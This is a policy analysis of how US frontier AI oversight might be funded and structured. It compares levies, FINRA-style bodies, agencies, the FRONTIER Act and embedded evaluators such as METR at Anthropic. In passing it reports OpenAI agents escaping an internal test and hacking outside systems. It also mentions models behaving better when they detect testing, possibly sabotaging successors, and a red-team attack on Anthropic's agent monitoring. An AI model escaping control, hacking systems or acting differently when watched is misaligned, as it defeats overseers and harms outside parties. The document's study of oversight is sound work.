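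Percentage limits also give the organisation only partial protection, because its guaranteed minimum falls when computing spending does. Suppose the law set the limits at 0.05 and 0.2 per cent of that spending. Spending of $500 billion would then allow a budget between $250 million and $1 billion. If an AI slump halved spending, the minimum would fall to $125 million, even though companies would still be using the dangerous models they had already built. A minimum in dollars, or a reserve large enough to cover a year or two, would be safer. At the end of 2025, the FDA's reserves would have covered only about 11 weeks.

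### Comparing the ways to pay

| Method | Stability | Adequacy | Burden on small firms | Leverage of the largest payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Depends on legislators | Any amount they will approve; $10 million a year for the US testing centre | None | None through payment |
| Drug-style fees | Steady for five years, then need renewal | Paid 77 per cent of drug review costs in 2025 | High without waivers | Shared with the industry when it negotiates |
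| Nuclear-style fees | Steady, unless many licensees close | Cover most of the NRC's budget | High for new designs | Would be high with only five AI developers |
| EU-style platform fee | Varies with users and profits | Could fail if the largest firms make losses | Low, because small platforms are exempt | Limited by the profit cap |
| Voluntary fund | Donors can stop | $12 million for the AI Safety Fund | None | High, because the donor can leave |
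| Charge on computing | Varies with computing spending | $500 million from a charge of about 0.1 per cent, on a broad base | Low and proportional to use | Depends on how few providers pay most of it |

The computing charge does best at raising enough money and limiting the burden on small firms, but Thomas may overstate how well it spreads influence. If the charge were based on the three companies' forecasts, Amazon would supply about 40 per cent of the money. Adding Microsoft and others would reduce that share, but it could still exceed the 20 per cent that each developer would pay if five split the cost equally. Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic, and Google builds frontier models itself.

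A large payer has much less power over its overseer when the law compels it to pay. It can sue or lobby for a lower rate, but unlike a donor, it can't respond to an unwelcome finding by immediately withdrawing its money. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body modelled on FINRA but without government oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA can rely on its members' money because American brokers generally have to join. Unless the law makes AI developers join too, the new body will depend on their willingness to keep paying.

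Public money would still be useful alongside a levy. Congress could pay for classified tests and a small permanent staff, so that both would continue through a slump in computing spending, and the levy could pay for expensive specialists and computing. To keep the levy from gradually replacing public money, as the drug fees have, the law would need to set a minimum public contribution that grew with both inflation and the regulator's workload.

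Congress would also have to decide how long the levy should last. Nobody yet knows the right budget for an AI regulator, so a review every few years makes sense. But if the levy expired at each review, companies could demand concessions in return for supporting its renewal. A permanent levy with a regular review of the rate would let Congress correct mistakes without giving companies that chance.

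## An industry-funded standards body or a government agency

A levy could pay for oversight of AI developers, but someone would still have to write the rules, test the models and decide what happens when one fails. In the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading companies proposed different bodies to do this. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. All three agreed that outsiders should test the most capable models before release, but they disagreed about who should have final authority.

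### How FINRA works

Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has more than 3,000 member firms. FINRA licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. Members' fees pay for this work, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

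FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees financial markets. FINRA drafts its own rules, but a new rule normally needs the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also rewrite or delete existing ones. Thomas notes that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors can't have significant business ties to a member firm, and industry governors must have a current or recent association with one.

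When FINRA's staff think a firm has broken a rule, they can settle with it or take the case to a hearing panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and expulsion generally ends its business with the public. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Critics say FINRA uses these powers too gently. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said the fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". If obeying a rule costs $10 million a year and a firm that breaks it has a one in five chance of getting caught each year, the fine has to exceed $50 million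 for obeying to be cheaper.

FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it may have an interest in finding bad brokers, but anyone can check that FINRA named no firms.

This record is evidence against self-regulation, but it only weakly supports using a government agency instead, because the SEC, itself a government agency, supervised FINRA throughout and could have pushed it to be stricter.

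### Hassabis, Google and the White House plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a new standards body. It would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier", and would test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

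Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent and that the body should ideally be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). But the essay doesn't say when the tests would become compulsory or who would decide that they worked. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told reporters that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" for making them compulsory, according to Kahn. Without one, developers could keep finding faults with the tests and delay the consequences of failing them.

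Google had proposed a similar body a month earlier, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). It would be called a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, "frontier model" could mean a model trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations, until experts devised a better test based on what models can do.

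The FARO would start by having each developer write and publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year that the company had followed it. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, because the audit would not judge whether its models were safe. Audits against common standards would come later. The auditors would report to the FARO in confidence, after companies had had a chance to correct problems. This would keep security flaws from hackers, but it would also leave the public unable to tell a good report from a bad one.

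Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Developers wanted a more predictable system. In June, Anthropic had disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of new government export controls, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any set procedure. OpenAI then changed a model at the government's request before releasing it.

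The report didn't settle what the new regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC has more experience supervising bodies like FINRA than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### A more detailed version

Thomas specifies much of what Hassabis and Google left open. Thomas would require every American company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations to join a self-regulatory organisation. A supervising agency would adjust that threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. Thomas would build the agency around CAISI's testers, keeping it in the Commerce Department but separating it from NIST.

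Members would elect the industry governors, so no company would automatically have a seat. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. To protect governors from the White House, they would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas thinks a private board is now more independent than a government commission.

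The board might be less independent of the companies. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the sitting independents and a majority of the industry governors. If there were ten industry governors, a candidate would need six of their votes, so five of them could block anyone they considered too strict. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule could also favour candidates who are unlikely to challenge the industry.

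The organisation's technical staff would draft the rules, which would need the supervisor's approval. Thomas expects that, without pressure, the members would write only enough rules to satisfy the law. So the supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate.

Separate enforcement staff would examine developers' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before any use, including internal use by the developer. The organisation could order extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions of released models. Developers could appeal to the board, the supervisor and then a federal court.

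Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinized. That is plausible when a rule costs one company much more than another. But because there are only about five members, they might also go easy on one another, each expecting the same in return.

Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government agency the same advantages, including high pay and industry funding, but says it never has. Existing bank regulators have some of these advantages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets its own pay scales and collects its budget from the banks. But it pays far less than the $1 million a year that Thomas uses as a benchmark for AI engineers.

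### Putting the government in charge

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out the aviation model in June. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. Under Amodei's plan, a qualified outsider would have to test every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If they showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The law would limit this power to those dangers and guard against political favouritism.

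Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private organisations do the testing. He and Hassabis therefore disagree more about when the tests should become compulsory and who should act on the results than about who should run them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would keep more of the work inside government. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks. Its examiners would then test the models, check that each company followed its framework and judge whether the framework was good enough.

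Private verifiers could help only after the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. The work would shift in stages:

- At first, the government would do every examination.
- Later, each developer would also choose a private verifier to examine it alongside the government.
- Eventually, two private verifiers could examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

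The government would always carry out some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills, and it would keep the power to punish developers. This would avoid relying on a market for verifiers that barely exists, but the government would have to hire many more of the specialists it already struggles to attract.

ARI also wants each set of standards to protect the public at least as well as the last. This would stop companies from gradually weakening the rules. But if the regulator set a needlessly strict standard in its first year, it could have to keep that standard until Congress changed the law or let it expire after nine years.

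### Competing private regulators

A different approach is to let several private regulators compete. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission should license them. Each regulator would write its own safety standards, and developers could choose a regulator to certify them or opt out. The idea builds on earlier work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

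Developers would join to gain protection from lawsuits. If someone used a certified developer's model to commit fraud or build a weapon, the victims generally couldn't sue the developer. Ball compares this to telephone companies, which don't have to compensate victims of phone fraud. The protection wouldn't cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI over an attack like the one in July.

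Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball responds that the commission could revoke the licence of a regulator that ignored violations, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $5 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $500 million. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that another client's disaster leads to the regulator losing its licence, the expected annual cost is $10 million, so the developer should choose a stricter regulator. If the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the expected cost is $2.5 million, and choosing the lenient regulator still saves the developer money.

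The commission might also hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence. If three of the five leading developers used that regulator, all three would be exposed to lawsuits at once. Protecting developers from lawsuits also gives them less reason to be careful and, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, less reason to slow down. Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to set technical standards, because juries without expertise would write them one case at a time. As one compromise, Ball suggests protecting developers only when the harm stays below a limit, such as $500 million.

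### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make licensed private verifiers compulsory for the largest companies. A developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year if, over three years, it had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If it had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, it would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

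The yearly auditor would check whether the company had kept its promises, while the verifier would judge whether those promises were good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and would report at least every six months. Under the bill, a level of risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This test is loose because a verifier who expected AI to cure many diseases could accept a great deal of risk.

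If a verifier recommended changes, the developer would have two weeks to explain what it would do. Only the commerce secretary could halt a release, through an emergency order. Other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer large enough to need a verifier has spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a year of fines for one violation would equal at most 11 per cent of that annual spending. Bennett's complaint about FINRA could apply here too, although the attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply.

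The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from lawsuits, rather than developers as Ball proposes. After a disaster, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for deliberate misconduct. Without such protection, few small firms would risk assessing a model that could do billions of dollars of damage. But the protection also removes a reason for verifiers to be thorough, and the bill relies instead on the threat of losing their licence. ARI thinks private verifiers generally shouldn't have immunity once the public depends on their work.

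The bill also lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. Developers keep learning to train better models with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

The same sponsors had circulated an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought blocking the state laws would make it do more harm than good.

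### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

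Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals it had been making since June. But Amodei's June essay proposed letting the government block a model that presented "unacceptable risks", a lower bar than the bill's requirement of imminent danger. Suppose a model gave terrorists a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people within two years. The expected number of deaths would be 100, twice the bill's threshold, yet a judge might not call the danger imminent.

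Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The government used export controls in June without having to meet such a test, which shows why that is possible. Whether the bill would also have limited the government's export control powers depends on its exact wording.

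Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism, but the promised revision concerned the part that would override state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In June the company had asked Congress not to block those laws without a "rigorous" federal replacement (The American Bazaar, 2026).

### Where the designs differ

| Design | Who can stop a release | Who writes the rules | Is joining compulsory? |
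|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass the body's tests | The standards body | Not at first |
| Google | Not specified | The FARO, with federal oversight | Yes, for developers of frontier models |
| Thomas | The organisation before release, the supervisor afterwards | The organisation, with the supervisor's approval | Yes |
| Amodei | The government | The government | Yes |
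| ARI | The government, with review by a court | The government | Yes |
| Ball | Nobody, but a developer can lose its protection from lawsuits | Each private regulator | No |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | The Commerce Department sets minimums; verifiers propose their own methods | Yes, above the spending and revenue thresholds |

The designs also differ in how they treat foreign and open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't recall it. Hassabis would apply the same tests to every frontier model, wherever it came from. But a Chinese company that gives its model away has little to gain from submitting it to an American body.

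Thomas would therefore put the duty on the American businesses that offer such models to customers. A cloud company could host a closed foreign model only if the self-regulatory organisation had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and a business using one would have to swear that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. This would cover most commercial use, but Thomas admits it wouldn't cover a criminal with a downloaded copy.

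Google hopes that governments will eventually accept one another's tests, which would save developers from repeating them. But Kahn points out that access to the American market gives the United States no leverage over a model that another government builds for its own army.

### Who would end up in control

Many critics expect the biggest AI companies to gain from whichever design is chosen, and some worry that the rules would shut out competitors. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", and Axios reports fears that start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with rules that large companies could easily handle. If complying cost $20 million a year, it would add 0.4 per cent to the costs of a company that spent $5 billion, but 20 per cent to those of one that spent $100 million.

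The designers' main reply is that small companies would be exempt. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act's toughest requirements would apply only to companies with billions in revenue. Such a law would burden the leading companies more than their challengers, which a company trying to shut out competition wouldn't normally want. The exemption is risky because a small company could still build a dangerous model. Thomas would have start-ups with frontier models join and vote, so that the largest companies didn't write the rules alone.

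In July, Sacks said that a body like the one Hassabis proposed would be better than direct government regulation, according to Kahn. Large companies would pay for this body and help run it, so it would be an odd solution if the main worry were that they would write rules to suit themselves. Sacks's position makes more sense if government power is the greater worry, or if a voluntary body seems unable to exclude anyone.

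Others fear the body would be too soft on the companies paying for it. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap for an industry bent on racing". In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. They also warn that public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, the industry would have a 12 to 10 majority if just two public governors sided with it.

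Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the people who decide what "safe" means. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. Neutral funding is hard to find, since Congress has given CAISI so little.

Thomas answers that any regulator can end up serving the industry, and that a supervisor able to write and enforce its own rules would keep the organisation from doing so. But the supervisor would have to be willing to use those powers, and Thomas notes that the SEC rarely edits FINRA's rules. An administration friendly to the AI industry could leave a weak organisation alone. It could also appoint a weak head of a government agency, so replacing the organisation with an agency wouldn't solve the problem. ARI's blueprint offers more protection, because the law would stop officials from lowering the standards.

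### What had happened by December 2026

None of these bodies existed by early December. The administration had not set up the regulator that Bessent helped plan, and had settled for September's voluntary accord. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning for themselves would have no government supervisor, so it would lack the threat that Thomas relies on to make members write strict rules.

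The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first, though its sponsors could then reintroduce it. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that insiders thought only a Senate bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had a chance before 2027. The three senators later came close to an agreement, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk.

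Amodei's November proposals went further than Anthropic's leaked draft by adding embedded evaluators and limits on pace. ARI's blueprint remained a proposal, and Ball's idea of competing regulators had not become federal law. California, however, has begun to decide who may audit AI. IAPP reports that the state's AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers.

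Six developers are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December, before any law specifies what those auditors must check or whom they must tell.

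## Inspectors inside companies, and who pays them

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model shortly before its release, after its developer had made most of the decisions about it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company instead, with access like an employee's. Anthropic had promised to admit such evaluators, and in October 2026 it announced that the first had started work.

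Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model could do damage while its developer is still using it internally, for example by sabotaging its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can judge from the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

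Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from the argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, well before outsiders would normally have examined them. Staff may also have known more than any test could show. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator who could talk to staff might have heard those warnings.

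### METR at Anthropic

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. Six employees of METR, the institute that investigated the Hugging Face attack, now do this at Anthropic. The company gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

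METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can only require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly that Anthropic required a removal and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed (Syzov, 2026, *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood*, a Ukrainian report).

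The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its broad conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason.

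The same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR can publish a finding its host dislikes. It is weaker evidence that METR could publish a more damaging one, such as that Anthropic should stop training a model, because it hasn't done so.

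If METR found a problem, Anthropic would decide what to do about it. METR has no power to halt training or delay a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR therefore can't do what a bank supervisor does, and that it also lacks the staff and the independence. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat living with or dating someone at the audited company as a conflict of interest.

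The objection about power is the hardest to answer. Having few inspectors is less of a problem, at least for some tasks. Earlier in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

An evaluator could help companies keep an agreement to slow down even if it had no power over them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such an agreement holds if each firm would soon learn that its rival had cheated. METR could report that a company had broken an agreed limit without revealing how the company's models work. But METR would need to be inside every company that signed, and a company planning to cheat could ask it to leave first, so the other companies would have to treat an eviction as cheating.

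### Donors and customers

METR is funded by donations. It accepts free access and computing credits from AI companies, but it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. METR says its donors made possible its assessment of four leading developers in early 2026, so donations can pay for serious oversight, at least as long as donors keep giving. But METR would still lose its most valuable source of evidence if the companies denied it access.

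Anthropic pays its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. It chose Accenture in September to attack its models in tests, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, which is at least 20 times the US testing centre's budget.

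Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet. There are also no standards for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't depend heavily on this contract for revenue. It earns about $70 billion a year, so even if it received all of Anthropic's $200 million, that would be only 0.3 per cent. The operational requirement is a bigger problem, and hard for Accenture to meet, because it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If its evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, they would be casting doubt on a product that their own colleagues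 rely on.

### OpenAI and the White House accord

OpenAI has also accepted outside evaluation. Early in 2026, METR assessed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). OpenAI has since published its own principles for outside assessments. Apollo Research welcomes such steps in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or money, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

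OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed September's White House accord, along with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
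- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start".

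An auditor could satisfy the accord without working inside the company. It could visit twice a year and read the monitoring team's records to assess whether the controls worked, but it would be unlikely to hear what worried the staff. The auditor's reports go to the company's directors. The directors can dismiss a careless chief executive, but they also answer to shareholders, who lose money when a release is late.

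### Examiners who live in the bank

Amodei took as a model the bank supervisors at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve, which keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks year-round. The examiners are public employees, and the law gives them access to the bank's records. If they find a problem, they can order the bank to fix it, and their agencies can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. They generally keep their findings secret, because a bad report could start a run on the bank.

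Banks pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiners or refuse them access. Senior examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised.

Even so, examiners can miss problems or treat banks too gently. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades made by its London office, although dozens of examiners worked at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left information about the trades out of its reports, and that the Comptroller's staff did not follow up when the traders repeatedly broke their risk limits. In 2009 the New York Fed had asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that examiners deferred too much to the banks.

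Powers also have little effect if supervisors are slow to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had seen many of the weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully enough.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had learned that an accident at one plant could turn the public against every operator. The title of sociologist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, comes from this idea.

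About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. The team grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and INPO tells the companies' chief executives the grades in private, so that a poor performer is embarrassed in front of its peers. The grades also affect what a plant pays the industry's mutual insurer. If a bad grade raised a plant's premium by $1 million a year, its managers would have a reason to improve even if they didn't care what their peers thought.

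INPO relied on the government for its toughest case. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and peer pressure helped remove the company's chief executive and president soon afterwards.

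AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's motive to inspect one another, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But nuclear plants mostly sell electricity in separate local markets, so they lose little by showing one another their methods. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see a direct rival's most valuable secrets. AI companies also have no mutual insurer to charge higher premiums for a bad grade, and no regulator that can close them down.

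### Boeing's engineers as government inspectors

The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. Boeing chose, paid and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent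 the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited in the report, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly, partly because Boeing had split the information between documents. But an expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound and worth improving. Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the employees manufacturers choose, and made it illegal to interfere with those employees' work.

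| Inspector | Employer | Who pays | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident bank examiner | Government | Mostly banks, through compulsory fees | The government |
| INPO team | INPO and other plants | Member companies | The plant's peers and insurer, backed by a regulator |
| Boeing employee acting for the FAA | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, if it learns of the problem |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Donors | Anthropic |
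| Accenture at Anthropic | Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Industry funds most of these inspectors, including the most powerful ones. Whether the company can choose the inspector, cut the inspector's pay or stop the work seems to matter more than who pays. These cases can't prove that, because banks, reactors and aircraft differ in many other ways.

### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the idea in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chose its auditor and paid for the audit.

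The researchers worked with the board on 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. The rest carried on as before. The new system had several parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which factory.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers returned to some factories without warning and repeated the measurements.
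- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors therefore missed at least 52 of every 59 offenders. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply a result of using more honest people. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear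 from a truthful report.

The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from changing who paid the auditors, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements all began together at the same factories. Perhaps the repeat measurements had most of the effect, and auditors would have become honest even if the factories had kept paying them. The bonus for accuracy started later, so comparing the two years gives some idea of its effect, but not of the separate effects of the other three changes.

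A change in the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it began charging the companies too, and then the difference disappeared. This was not a randomized experiment, so something else could have changed in 1974, but Moody's ratings of the same bonds make a good comparison.

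### A clearing house for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes applying parts of the Gujarat system to AI. A federal clearing house would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and decide which auditor examined which company. The government would oversee the auditing firms. The proposal uses private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

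Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report creates a 50 per cent chance that the developer will switch firms, the auditor loses $10 million in expected income. The auditor would not lose this income if the clearing house assigned the work.

That holds only if the auditor sells the developer nothing else. Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic, no matter who assigned and paid for the audits. The clearing house would need to exclude firms with large commercial ties to the companies they audit, which would rule out many consultancies with enough staff to do the work.

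Making the fees optional is a bigger weakness. Gujarat's factories had to be audited, and those in the new system couldn't go back to their old auditors. If the clearing house were voluntary, a developer with something to hide could stay out and hire a friendly auditor. Developers that joined could threaten to leave and stop paying fees after a bad report. A law that made membership compulsory would solve both problems.

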